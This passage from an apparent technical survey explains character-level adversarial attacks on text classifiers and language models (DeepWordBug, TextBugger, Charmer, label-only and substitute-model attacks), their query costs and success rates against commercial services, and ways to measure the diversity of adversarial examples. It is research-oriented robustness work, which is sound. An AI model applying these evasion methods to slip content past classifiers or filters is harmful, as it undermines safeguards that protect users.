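- Replace-1: F for the whole text, minus F for the text with word i replaced by the unknown token.
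- Temporal Head: F for the first i words, minus F for the first i − 1 words.
- Temporal Tail: F for the text from word i to the end, minus F for the text from word i + 1 to the end.
- Combined: the Temporal Head score plus λ times the Temporal Tail score, where the attacker picks the weight λ.

An attacker can't normally submit the unknown token itself, but a nonsense word should have the same effect on a word-level model. With λ = 1, the four scores for the review might be as follows.

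| Word | Replace-1 | Temporal Head | Temporal Tail | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| warm | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| and | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| funny | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| film | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Temporal Head ranks "warm" first because the model has not yet processed "funny", so the first positive word changes its prediction a lot. The other three scores rank "funny" first. The Replace-1 scores are small because the review has two positive words, and one remains when the other is replaced. Misspelling only "funny" lowers the confidence from 95% to 80%. Misspelling both words might lower it to 45%, a drop of 50 percentage points, although the drops from misspelling each word alone add up to only 22. A ranking that scores one word at a time misses such interactions.

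DeepWordBug then goes down the list and misspells each word at random, by a swap, substitution, deletion or insertion. The published algorithm continues until it reaches the edit limit, without checking whether the model's answer has already changed. It queries the model only to rank the words, so the number of queries grows linearly with the length of the text. Replace-1 needs six queries for the review, one for the original and one for each of its five words.

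Gao and colleagues tested the scores on eight datasets, allowing up to 30 edits per text. The target networks were a word-level LSTM, which reads words in order and keeps a running memory, and a character-level CNN, which looks for patterns in short stretches of text. The table gives the mean decrease in accuracy as a percentage of the original accuracy.

| How the attack chose its targets | Word-level LSTM | Character-level CNN |
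|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.82% | 10.97% |
| Size of the gradient (white-box) | 16.46% | 22.06% |
| Replace-1 | 63.02% | 48.58% |
| Temporal Head | 44.40% | 11.05% |
| Temporal Tail | 68.05% | 31.79% |
| Combined | 64.38% | 30.35% |

The choice of words matters a great deal. However, the table wrongly lists the gradient method's effect on the LSTM for AG's News as a 10.13% decrease in accuracy. The paper reports that accuracy fell from 90.5% to 48.5%, which is a decrease of 46%. Correcting this raises the method's mean from 16.46% to about 21%, still far behind the other scores.

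Gao and colleagues conclude that the gradient is a poor measure of a word's importance, because an attack that used it did worse than one without access to it. But their baseline used only the size of the gradient, which measures how sensitive the model is to small changes at that position. HotFlip compares the derivatives for a specific old character and a specific new one, so the result is not much evidence against HotFlip.

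Temporal Head was no better than random choice on the CNN, which is not surprising because the score assumes that a network reads its input in order. The CNN's accuracy also fell less in general, probably in part because of the edit limit. In a character-level model, 30 edits change only 30 characters, but in a word-level model they can wipe out 30 whole words.

### TextBugger: testing several misspellings

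DeepWordBug's random misspellings work well when every misspelling becomes the same unknown token. For other models, it may matter which misspelling the attacker uses. TextBugger tests a few and keeps the best one. In its black-box version, it works as follows:

1. It submits each sentence separately and discards those that the model labels differently from the whole text. It sorts the rest by the model's confidence.
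2. Within a sentence, it deletes each word in turn and ranks the words by how much the confidence drops.
3. For the top word, it generates five candidates: one with an added space, one with a deleted letter, one with two letters swapped, one with a similar-looking or neighbouring character, and one in which a related word replaces the whole word.
4. It submits all five, keeps the one that lowers the confidence most, and moves on to the next word if the answer has not changed.

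For "funny", the candidates might be "fun ny", "funy", "fnuny", "fumny" and "hilarious". A word-level model would treat "funy", "fnuny" and "fumny" alike, so its confidence would be 80% for each. With "fun ny" it might be 90%, because "fun" is still a positive word, and replacing "funny" with "hilarious" might not change the confidence. TextBugger would keep one of the three misspellings and move on to "warm", which has only four candidates because it is too short for the swap rule. Misspelling "warm" would lower the confidence to 45% and change the model's prediction, after about 15 queries in total.

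TextBugger also checks that the meaning has not changed too much. It uses a separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, to turn the original and altered texts into vectors, and ends the attack if their similarity falls to 0.8 or below, out of a maximum of 1.

Li and colleagues (2019) tested TextBugger on commercial sentiment services. The table shows its success rates against four of these services on long film reviews.

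| Service | DeepWordBug | TextBugger | Words changed by TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud NLP | 43.6% | 70.1% | 1.9% |
| IBM Watson | 34.5% | 97.1% | 8.6% |
| Microsoft Azure | 56.3% | 100% | 5.7% |
| Amazon AWS | 68.1% | 100% | 1.2% |

The reviews average 216 words, and changing two or three of them was typically enough to fool Amazon's service. TextBugger took 4.61 seconds per review on that service, compared with 43.98 for DeepWordBug. TextBugger also had the higher success rate on all ten systems in the study, for both long and short reviews.

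These results are for old versions of the services, and the companies told Li and colleagues that they would fix the problems in their next versions. The comparison was also uneven, because TextBugger could replace whole words and DeepWordBug could not. Some of the services were poor even without an attack. ParallelDots labelled only 54.5% of the short reviews correctly, when guessing would give about 50%, so TextBugger's 91.7% success rate against it is weak evidence of the attack's strength.

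### Charmer: testing every position

TextBugger and DeepWordBug rank words, then pick a letter within the word more or less at random. Charmer, the attack by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, ranks individual positions. A 21-character review has 43 positions, counting the 21 characters and the 22 gaps before, between and after them.

Charmer ranks positions by putting a space in each one in turn as a test character and measuring the loss. A space between two letters gives a text such as "a warm and fun ny film", and a space in place of a letter gives "a warm and f nny film". Where the text already has a space, Charmer removes it, as in "a warmand funny film". It then takes the n positions with the highest loss, tries every symbol and a deletion at each, and keeps the resulting text with the highest loss. If the model's answer has not changed, Charmer repeats the process on the new text, up to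 a maximum number of edits.

Charmer's loss is the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the correct one, so the attack moves towards whichever wrong label is closest. The loss reaches zero at the point where the model's answer changes.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues set n to 20. One edit to the review then takes 43 queries to rank the positions and 20 × 28 = 560 to test the edits, 603 in total. Trying every symbol in every position would take 1,204. The difference grows with the length of the text. The average text in SST-2, a collection of short film reviews, has about 214 positions, so with the same alphabet one edit takes about 774 queries instead of nearly 6,000. Higher values of n raised the success rate only slightly, and 20 positions chosen at random did much worse than the top 20.

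Charmer ranks the positions again after every edit, while DeepWordBug and TextBugger don't re-rank their words. In the review, the letters of "warm" become more important once "funny" is misspelt, and the new ranking reflects this. But Charmer makes one edit at a time and never undoes one, so it can miss two edits that work only in combination. HotFlip's beam search reduces this risk somewhat because it keeps several candidate edit sequences at each step.

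The table compares five attacks on a BERT model that classifies AG's News items. Charmer-Fast is Charmer with n = 1. The attack by Pruthi and colleagues searches for the best permitted edit at each step without ranking positions first.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean edit distance | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 50.85% | 19.79 | 1.53 |
| DeepWordBug | 60.51% | 11.75 | 0.81 |
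| Pruthi and colleagues | 90.02% | 6.25 | 49.47 |
| Charmer-Fast | 95.86% | 4.85 | 3.12 |
| Charmer | 98.51% | 3.68 | 8.74 |

If anything, the mean distances understate Charmer's lead. They include only successful attacks, so an attack can have a lower mean because it fails on the difficult texts. This happened with Charmer-Fast on RTE, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Its mean distance was 1.36, against 1.55 for full Charmer, but it succeeded on 89.55% of texts instead of 97.01%.

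Charmer-Fast also worked on Llama 2-Chat 7B, a chat model from 2023 that the researchers prompted to act as a classifier. It succeeded on 93.5–97.1% of texts in three tasks, compared with about 50% in each for DeepWordBug. To save time on this larger model, the researchers masked each token to find the most important ones, then tested only the positions inside those tokens.

### Why papers rank the attacks differently

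In Li and colleagues' tests, TextBugger beat DeepWordBug on every system. In Abad Rocamora and colleagues' tests on BERT, the order depends on the dataset:

| Dataset | Task | DeepWordBug | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | News topic | 60.51% | 50.85% |
| SST-2 | Sentiment | 81.39% | 68.49% |
| MNLI | Relation between two sentences | 84.88% | 85.36% |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 71.57% | 75.77% |
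| RTE | Whether one sentence follows from another | 65.67% | 74.13% |

The two attacks have different constraints, which probably explains part of the reversal. TextBugger fails if the similarity between the original and altered text falls below 0.8, while DeepWordBug limits only the number of edits. On AG's News, DeepWordBug's altered texts had an average similarity of 0.78 to the originals, so many of its successes would have failed under TextBugger's rule.

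The papers also used different settings. Li and colleagues set DeepWordBug to change 10% of the words in each text, while Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran both attacks with default settings.

Constraints on replacements can matter even more. Ebrahimi and colleagues adapted HotFlip to replace whole words, and required each new word to have a similar meaning and the same part of speech as the original without being a form of the same word. With one or two replacements, they found only 41 adversarial examples, from 2% of the correctly classified film reviews. The character version had succeeded on more than 90% of news items. Both versions estimated the effect of each change in the same way, but they differed in their models, texts and edit limits as well as their constraints.

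The best method can also depend on the target model. Of DeepWordBug's scoring methods, Temporal Tail did best on the LSTM but was well behind Replace-1 on the CNN. The edit limit matters too, since an attack that makes poor use of each edit can catch up when it is allowed 30. Success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare. The most informative comparisons run all the attacks on the same model and texts, with the same constraints and number of queries.

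### The cost in queries

The times in the Charmer comparison come from a single powerful graphics card that can process many altered texts at once. An attacker who uses a commercial service pays for each query, and sending many nearly identical texts may attract attention. For a news item of 40 words and 240 characters, DeepWordBug needs about 41 queries. Charmer keeps the edit distance low but needs about 1,040 queries for each edit, even with an alphabet of only 27 symbols. Four edits therefore take more than 4,000 queries, roughly a hundred times as many as DeepWordBug needs.

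*Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025) tries to reduce the number of queries the ranking step needs. It studies attacks that replace words with synonyms, but these attacks find the important words in much the same way as TextBugger does. The standard method removes one word at a time, which takes 200 queries for a 200-word review. Binary search removes each half of the text in turn and continues with the half whose removal worsens the model's prediction more. It takes about 16 queries to narrow the same review down to a single word.

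Binary search is meant to save queries, but on film reviews averaging 215 words it used more in total than the standard method against all six models. Against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, successful attacks took an average of 484 queries with binary search and 425 with the standard method. Binary search can overlook important words, and its attacks changed 9% of the text instead of 7%. Each extra word required another search and more synonyms to test.

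Belde and colleagues then combined the two methods. Their best version removes each sentence in turn to find the one that matters most, then does the same with each word in that sentence. For a 200-word review with ten 20-word sentences, finding the first word takes 10 + 20 = 30 queries. Against DistilBERT, the average number of queries fell to 362, with almost the same success rate. TextBugger also starts with sentences, but it submits each one alone instead of removing it.

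The paper illustrates its headline saving of about 26% with a drop from 484 to 362 queries, but 484 is the figure for binary search. Compared with the standard method, the saving is 15%. Against Llama 3, the sentence method needed 436 queries at best, more than the 430 needed by the standard method.

### When the model returns only a label

DeepWordBug, TextBugger and Charmer need the model's scores to rank words or positions, so they don't suit a service that returns only a label.

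Many label-only attacks therefore change words at random until the label changes, then restore as much of the original as they can while keeping the wrong label. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, argue that most such attacks are too greedy because they settle one word at a time and never return to it, which can rule out better combinations. LBA instead repeatedly picks one of the changed words at random, swaps in another synonym, and decides partly by chance whether to query the model with the result. It favours candidates that stay close to the original and positions that have often been involved in a change of label. Guo and colleagues report that LBA outperformed earlier label-only attacks on six models, including GPT-4o.

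*PivotAttack* (2026) describes an attack that starts from the original text instead. It looks for the few words that keep the label from changing and changes those. With a limit of 100 queries per text, it succeeded on only 9.7% of Yelp reviews against BERT, and the attacks it was compared with did no better. Belde and colleagues' attacks succeeded on 97–98% of Yelp reviews against DistilBERT, but they had access to scores and typically used more than 300 queries. With the same 100-query limit, however, PivotAttack succeeded on 93.5% of Yahoo questions against Qwen2.5, a large language model with no special training for the task, so label-only attacks are not generally weak. The target and the task can evidently matter more than the details of the search.

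Another way to save queries is to attack a substitute model. In *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) studied language models that don't keep to a fixed list of labels. For example, a model asked to choose among emotions such as "Joy" and "Sadness" may answer "Happy", which isn't on the list. The researchers collected the target model's answers for 50 texts, grouped the answers into a few broad categories, and trained a small model to predict the category. They then searched for adversarial examples on the small model, which took no queries to the target, and submitted each example to the target only once.

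This succeeded on at most 50.81% of texts. The count of one query per text excludes the queries used to get the first 50 answers. The definition of success is also generous, because any change of label counts, even from "Joy" to "Happy".

Attacking a substitute model works only if the adversarial examples also fool other models. Gao and colleagues found that they often do, as texts that DeepWordBug altered to fool one LSTM reduced the accuracy of other LSTMs from around 90% to 20–50%. Charmer's examples were much less successful on models they were not made for. One plausible reason is that a misspelt word disappears from the input of any word-level model, whereas Charmer makes just enough edits to mislead one model.

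An attacker can also use several attacks in turn. *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) starts from the observation that different label-only attacks succeed on different texts. The strongest attacks tend to succeed on many of the same texts, so adding a weaker attack to a strong one can help more than adding a second strong one. *OASIS* looks for the best sequence of three attacks from a pool of seven, which allows 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 sequences. Testing all of them would take too many queries, so it uses an evolutionary search that combines and modifies promising sequences, and evaluates each candidate on 100 film reviews with BERT as the target.

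The chosen sequence stays the same for other models and datasets. Each attack starts from the original text and can use only the queries left over from the previous ones. Chen and colleagues report that the sequence consistently beat both individual attacks and hand-built sequences. Because the attacks share one query budget, the improvement does not come from allowing more attempts.

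## What diversity of adversarial examples means and how to measure it

*OASIS* combines attacks because different attacks succeed on different texts. A success rate alone doesn't show this variety, and researchers seldom measure it. *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (2021) compares attacks on eight measures, including success rate, number of queries and grammar, none of which measures how much the adversarial examples differ from one another. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Adversarial Datasets*, reviewed 52 papers on ways to describe text data. They note that the field has no established method for measuring how adversarial edits change a dataset. They also treat diversity as separate from difficulty, and a collection can indeed be very hard for a model even if all its examples use the same kind of edit.

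### Five things that can vary

In a set of adversarial examples, at least five things can vary:

- the strings, meaning the altered texts themselves;
- the types of edit, such as deletions and swaps;
- the words that the attack edits;
- the token sequences that the model receives;
- the weaknesses in the model that the examples expose.

Variety in one of these doesn't imply variety in another. For example, suppose a word-level classifier is given reviews of the form "this film is clumsy" and answers "positive" whenever it finds no negative word. The table shows three sets of altered reviews, with each review identified by its last word.

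| Last words | Strings | Edit types | Edited words | Token sequences | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clmsy, clumzy, clmusy, clumssy | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| clmsy, tedous, borng, dredful | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| garbge, garage | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The top row applies four types of edit to "clumsy", and the middle row deletes a letter from each of four words. The classifier receives the same input for all of these reviews, because each one becomes "this film is" followed by the unknown token. The bottom row has only two deletions in one word, but they produce different inputs because "garage" is in the dictionary and "garbge" is not. The smallest set therefore exposes two weaknesses. The classifier labels a review positive when the last word is unknown, and also when it is "garage", which makes no sense here.

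The number of token sequences depends on the model. A byte-level model, for example, would receive a different sequence for every string. The number of weaknesses depends partly on judgement, since one could describe both faults in the bottom row as a failure to use context.

### Strings and n-grams

Counting distinct strings is easy, but it ignores how similar they are, so two spellings of "clumsy" count as much as two unrelated reviews. *Adversarial SQL Injection Generation with LLM-Based Architectures* (2026), a study of attacks on databases, instead measures how much a new string differs from the most similar string already in the set. It divides the edit distance between the two by the length of the longer one. For example, "this film is clumzy" and "this film is clumssy" are two edits apart and the longer has 20 characters, so the result is 0.1.

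This measure can't get very high for character attacks. If two altered texts are each within k edits of the same original, they are at most 2k edits apart, because undoing the first set of edits and making the second turns one into the other. With four edits per example, two versions of a 240-character news item differ by at most eight edits, so the measure can't exceed about 3%. An attack that makes few edits will look less diverse than one that makes many, so a fair comparison needs the same edit limit for both.

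Other measures count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Distinct-2 is the number of different two-word sequences in a set of texts divided by the total number of words. Self-BLEU is based on BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how many n-grams a text shares with reference texts. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) describes computing BLEU for each text in the set with all the others as references, then averaging the scores. A lower self-BLEU means a more diverse set.

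Misspellings improve both scores almost automatically. Suppose three reviews each read "a clumsy film". Together they have nine words and two different two-word sequences, so distinct-2 is 2/9, or 0.22. If an attack misspells "clumsy" in three different ways, there are six different sequences and the score triples to 0.67, even though a word-level model that replaces every unknown word with the same token still receives the same input three times.

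Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues (2021), in *A Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attack on Text Classifiers*, measured distinct-2 before and after several attacks, including DeepWordBug and TextBugger. In the table, the DSTC dataset contains requests to a dialogue system, and the Rotten Tomatoes dataset contains film reviews.

| Texts | AG's News | DSTC | SST-2 | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
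| Unaltered | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| After TextBugger | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| After DeepWordBug | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

Both attacks raised the score on every dataset. The increase was largest for DSTC, probably because its requests repeat many phrases and misspellings break up the repetition. DeepWordBug scored at least as high as every other attack in the study, including the one Fursov and colleagues designed to write new sentences with a language model. Its high score reflects how distinct-2 is calculated more than how diverse its examples are.

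The scores also appear to cover all altered texts, whether or not they fooled the model. On AG's News, DeepWordBug lowered the model's accuracy only from 95% to 93%, so very few of the altered texts were adversarial examples. It seems better to compute diversity only over successful attacks, as *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains* (2017) does for non-text data.

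Text length can distort these scores too. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) tested how much a file of texts shrinks under compression, since repetitive text compresses well. Full news articles, averaging 452 words, shrank by a factor of 2.62, and their first three sentences alone by 2.37. The longer texts look less diverse although they come from the same articles. The paper recommends reporting text length alongside compression, self-BLEU and a count of repeated long n-grams. Character edits barely change a text's length, so two attacks on the same texts are comparable in this respect, but an attack on news items and one on short reviews are not.

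### The entropy of edit types

Entropy measures how evenly a set is spread over categories. If p_i is the share of edits that belong to type i, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

The entropy of the edit types is 0 if all edits are of one type. With m types, it reaches its maximum of log₂ m when all are equally common.

Ebrahimi and colleagues report that HotFlip used substitutions around 80% of the time and deletions twice as often as insertions. Deletions therefore made up about 13.3% of the total and insertions about 6.7%.

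| Edit type | Share (p) | −p log₂ p |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 0.800 | 0.258 |
| Deletion | 0.133 | 0.388 |
| Insertion | 0.067 | 0.260 |
| Total | 1.000 | 0.906 |

The entropy is about 0.91 bits, and the maximum for three types is log₂ 3 = 1.58. Since 2^0.91 is about 1.9, HotFlip's edits are roughly as varied as a set with two equally common types. The 80% figure for substitutions is rounded, and the entropy is sensitive to it. The entropy would be 1.04 bits with 75% substitutions and 0.75 bits with 85%.

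If DeepWordBug uses its four types of edit equally often, the entropy of its edit types is 2 bits. By this measure it is far more diverse than HotFlip, even though a word-level model usually receives the same unknown token whichever edit DeepWordBug makes. Entropy also depends on how edits are categorized. HotFlip can replace a letter with any symbol in its alphabet, so its entropy would be much higher if each replacement symbol counted as a separate type.

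The same formula works for edited words, and it reflects how evenly the edits are spread, which a simple count of distinct words does not. For example, two sets of 100 edits might each affect ten different words. If every word in the first set has ten edits, the entropy is 3.32 bits. If "good" has 91 edits in the second set and the other nine words have one each, the entropy is only 0.72 bits. The calculation should use the original words, because "goood" and "g00d" are both edits to "good".

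### Token sequences

To count distinct token sequences, one runs each altered text through the target model's tokeniser and removes duplicates. In an example from *LiteToken* (2026), "assembly" is a single token, but "asssembly" is split into "ass" and "sembly".

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, use a graded version, the token-edit distance, which counts edits to tokens instead of characters. In the "assembly" example it is 2, for one substitution and one insertion. At the same rate of corruption, replacing random characters changed the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as removing whole words did, depending on the tokeniser. Altıntaş and colleagues likewise observe that tokenisers with smaller units split misspelt text more consistently. A count of token sequences for one model may therefore be wrong for another.

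A model may handle many different token sequences equally well. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) kept the text unchanged but split it into tokens in random ways that the tokeniser would not normally choose. Across 20 benchmarks, models trained to follow instructions kept up to 93.4% of their original performance. So a thousand new token sequences could expose few weaknesses, or none.

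Edits that disturb the tokens equally can also do different amounts of damage. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, added keyboard typos or swaps to 500 maths questions for Llama 3.1 8B. Typos and swaps broke up the tokens almost equally, scoring 0.080 and 0.079 on the paper's measure, but the model answered 64.2% of questions correctly with typos and 68.2% with swaps. That gap is small for 500 questions, and the paper's main test of the same model reversed the order, with 51.8% for typos and 42.0% for swaps. These results don't establish which edit is worse for Llama, but they give little reason to assume that edits do equal damage when they disturb the tokens equally.

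### Overlap between the texts that attacks break

Weaknesses are the hardest of the five to measure, because nobody has a complete list of a model's faults to count from. A practical substitute is to run two families of edits on the same texts and compare which texts each one breaks. The number that at least one family breaks is

union = broken by A + broken by B − broken by both

Suppose that family A breaks 60 of 100 texts and family B breaks 55. (These counts are invented.)

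| Broken by both | Union | Texts that B adds to A | Broken by both, as a share of the union |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 65 | 5 | 77% |
| 25 | 90 | 30 | 28% |

The success rates are the same in both rows, but in the bottom row family B breaks six times as many texts that family A missed. If the two families broke texts independently, we would expect them to share 60 × 55 / 100 = 33 texts, for a union of 82. An overlap of 50 is well above 33, which suggests that the families exploit related weaknesses, while an overlap of 25 is below it, which suggests that they complement each other.

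A large overlap may also arise because the model had low confidence in its original labels for some texts, so that almost any edit changes the label. Comparing only texts that the model originally labelled with high confidence would reduce this problem. Two families can also break the same text through different weaknesses, for instance if one makes a word disappear and the other turns it into a different word. As with success rates, the comparison is fair only if both families have the same limits on edits and queries.

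### How researchers have measured diversity

Three studies of attacks from 2020 to 2025 explicitly aim for diverse examples, but all three concern words or whole sentences, not characters.

Ren, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models*, trained a network to write adversarial film reviews from scratch. They argue that editing existing texts can't produce enough variety because labelled texts are limited. They generated a million reviews and counted one as unique if no other contained 80% or more of its four-word sequences. More than 70% were unique. On average, less than 18% of a review's four-word sequences appeared in the training data, so the network was not simply copying.

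This test would be far too lenient for character attacks. A 20-word review has 17 four-word sequences, and a misspelling near the middle changes four of them, or 24%, so a copy with that one typo would pass as unique. The same is true of any review of up to 22 words.

Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, trained a language model to write paraphrases that a classifier mislabels. The model writes 48 paraphrases of each sentence. Ordinary beam search tends to return near-duplicates, so they also tried diverse beam search, which divides the candidates into groups and rewards differences between groups. Their "low-diversity" version used six groups, and their "high-diversity" version used 48.

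Roth and colleagues measured diversity by converting the successful paraphrases into vectors that represent meaning, grouping similar vectors into clusters and counting the clusters. The low-diversity version produced the most clusters, although the high-diversity version produced the most distinct two-word sequences. They think that many of the high-diversity version's outputs were degenerate and ended up in the same cluster.

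*Can LLMs Deceive CLIP?* (Ahn, Yun and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. A language model rewrites a correct caption into a wrong one that CLIP scores higher than the original, such as "a bed is sitting on a baby" for a picture of a baby sitting on a bed. Unlike character attacks, which are meant to preserve the meaning of the text, this attack has to change it.

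Ahn and colleagues label every word that the attack inserts or deletes with the operation, the part of speech and the word's dictionary form. Inserting "man", for example, gives "insertion, noun, man". They then compute the entropy of these labels over the whole set, leaving out captions that differ too much from the original. Because the label includes the word itself, this measure differs from the entropy of edit types in the HotFlip calculation. If the measure were applied unchanged to character attacks, it would count each new misspelling as a new word and have the same flaw as distinct-2.

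### Success, transfer and naturalness

The success rate counts each original text once, no matter how many adversarial examples the attack finds for it. Roth and colleagues' best model for film reviews succeeded on 85.5% of texts and found an average of 19.6 successful paraphrases per text. If it had found only one paraphrase for each text it succeeded on, its success rate would have been the same.

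Optimising for success can reduce diversity. Ahn and colleagues trained their language model on its own successful captions, which raised the success rate on images from 19.2% to 42.0% but lowered the entropy from 7.57 to 7.45. They then selected, from the successful candidates for each image, the training caption that most increased the entropy of the whole set. This raised entropy to 7.75 without lowering the success rate, which was 42.1%. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) also measures success and diversity separately while training a language model to attack another. In one run, the average distance between the attacks fell to 64% of its starting value.

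Transferability is the extent to which examples made for one model fool others. Captions that Ahn and colleagues selected to fool CLIP succeeded 42.1% of the time against CLIP and between 19.8% and 29.4% against three similar models. A set of similar examples can transfer well if other models share the weakness they exploit, as word-level models do with misspelt words.

Naturalness is separate from diversity. Random strings of letters would score very well on most measures of diversity, but nobody could read them. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) warns that diversity can come at the cost of quality, and Roth and colleagues' high-diversity version produced the least fluent sentences. A high success rate can also hide poor quality. When Ren and colleagues removed the part of their system that kept reviews realistic, the success rate on short film reviews rose from 90.2% to 94.1%, but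 the share of reviews that people labelled as intended fell from 75% to 15%.

### When a tester needs diversity

One adversarial example is enough to prove that a model is not robust on a given text. Testing whether an attacker can get a particular message past a filter requires the strongest attack available, but only one example that works. Ebrahimi and colleagues designed HotFlip for this kind of worst-case test.

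Diversity matters more to a developer who is repairing the model and needs to know what faults remain after fixing the first. Attackers may also want variety, because varied attacks can go unnoticed for longer, as *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains* points out.

Estimating how often ordinary typos cause wrong answers requires a sample that contains each kind of error about as often as users make it. The worst case alone wouldn't give this estimate, and a set chosen for diversity would contain too many rare errors.

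The purpose also determines which kind of diversity to measure. Distinct strings matter when testing a spelling corrector, because it has to restore "clmsy" and "clumzy" separately, but those two strings are equivalent tests for a word-level classifier with no corrector.

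## Why a single family of edits yields similar examples

A thousand adversarial examples made with one rule may have a lot in common. The argument for expecting this has five steps:

1. A rule reaches only some of the strings within a given edit distance.
2. The tokeniser can turn many of those strings into the same input.
3. Attacks that rank words by importance keep choosing the same few words.
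4. Attacks that keep the highest-scoring edit favour whichever type the target handles worst.
5. Classifiers can recognise an attack from its output, which suggests that its examples share some features.

None of these steps holds for every attack and every model.

### The strings a rule can reach

There are 434 strings of letters one edit away from the word "computer": 226 by insertion, 200 by substitution and eight by deletion. An attack that only deletes letters can produce fewer than 2% of them, or only six if it must keep the first and last letters. An attack that only swaps neighbouring letters has seven options, or five with the ends fixed. In short texts, such limits can leave very few options. For "good film", the usual constraints allowed only one swap.

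But the rule that defines a family of edits can also be broad. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), a study of CLIP's text encoder, treats character attacks in general as edits that keep the Levenshtein distance small. A family defined only by that limit includes every string within that distance of the original.

Even a narrow rule usually allows many different strings in longer texts. For example, deleting any four characters from a 240-character news item gives up to 135 million results. However, deletions cannot split a word in two or replace an "o" with a "0". A narrow rule therefore excludes whole kinds of change, but a shortage of possible strings is a weak reason to expect similar examples unless the text is short.

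### Different misspellings, same token

Gao and colleagues illustrate DeepWordBug's four edit types with the word "Computer". The table shows the input that two kinds of model receive for each misspelling. WordPiece, the tokeniser that BERT uses, takes the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches the start of the word, then repeats this on the rest of the word. The splits in the table assume a small invented vocabulary that contains "computer", "comp" and "com", the continuations "er", "ter" and "ut", and all the individual letters.

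| Spelling | Edit | Word-level model | WordPiece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | None | computer | computer |
| Comptuer | Swap | unknown | comp + t + u + er |
| Computnr | Substitution | unknown | comp + ut + n + r |
| Compter | Deletion | unknown | comp + ter |
| Comnputer | Insertion | unknown | com + n + p + ut + er |

The word-level model receives the same unknown token for all four misspellings. Gao and colleagues compared the edit types on AG's News by attacking a word-level LSTM with an edit distance limit of 30, and found that the choice made little difference. Swaps did somewhat worse because each counts as two edits, so the attack could misspell only 15 words instead of 30. The size of the model's dictionary hardly mattered either, at least between 5,000 and 20,000 words.

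This collapse greatly reduces the number of distinct inputs. The review "a warm and funny film" has five words, and each is either in a word-level model's vocabulary or not. Unless a misspelling is itself in the vocabulary, an attacker can produce at most 2⁵ − 1 = 31 distinct altered inputs, no matter how many misspellings they try.

The experiment provides little evidence about other kinds of model. Gao and colleagues compared the four edit types only on the word-level LSTM, and used only substitutions against their character-level network. WordPiece splits the four misspellings in the table into four different sequences of two to five tokens. BERT's real vocabulary is much larger and may split them differently, but it includes every English letter, so none of the four would become an unknown token.

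Real subword tokenisers break up misspelt words in this way. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) gives the example of "young", which is a single token, while the typo "youneg" is split into "you" and "neg". Tao and colleagues measured the effect on five families of tokenisers, including WordPiece and byte-pair encoding. When they replaced 10% of characters at random, each replacement changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average. Removing a whole word changed only 1.0 to 1.7.

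Subword tokenisers can still map different edits to the same token. Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* explains that if WordPiece can't match part of a word, it replaces the whole word with the unknown token, whereas byte-pair encoding marks only the missing characters as unknown. An attack that inserts a symbol missing from a WordPiece vocabulary therefore turns the word into the same unknown token whichever such symbol it uses, as it would in a word-level model.

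Other tokenisers turn altered words back into the originals. In *What Models Know About Their Attackers*, Xie, Brophy and colleagues (2021) found that their BERT tokeniser turned "îs" back into "is". The tokeniser of XGLM, a multilingual language model, converts decorative Unicode letters into ordinary ones. When Altıntaş and colleagues tested decorative letters and similar formatting, the model with this tokeniser lost 11% of its accuracy, compared with an average loss of 53% across all 14 models. An attack on this model that used only decorative letters could produce many different strings, but few would work.

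The unknown-token collapse is thus strong evidence about word-level models, but most current language models use subword tokenisers. For those models, one has to run the tokeniser on the edited texts and count the distinct token sequences it produces.

### Ranking and the same few words

The 2020 survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* found that most attacks follow the same two steps, first finding the word that matters most to the prediction and then replacing it with something that helps the attacker. *destroR* (2025), a benchmark for Bangla language models, describes its word-replacement attack in the same terms.

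For a word-level model, ranking reduces the 31 possible inputs for "a warm and funny film" to at most five, because DeepWordBug ranks the words once and then misspells the top word, the top two, and so on. If the edit limit is also fixed, only one input remains. Running the attack again with different random misspellings then produces new strings but the same input.

The same words also recur across texts. Li and colleagues collected the words that TextBugger ranked as important in negative film reviews when attacking a convolutional network. The most frequent included "bad", "awful", "stupid", "worst" and "terrible". For toxic comments, the most frequent words were mostly obscenities.

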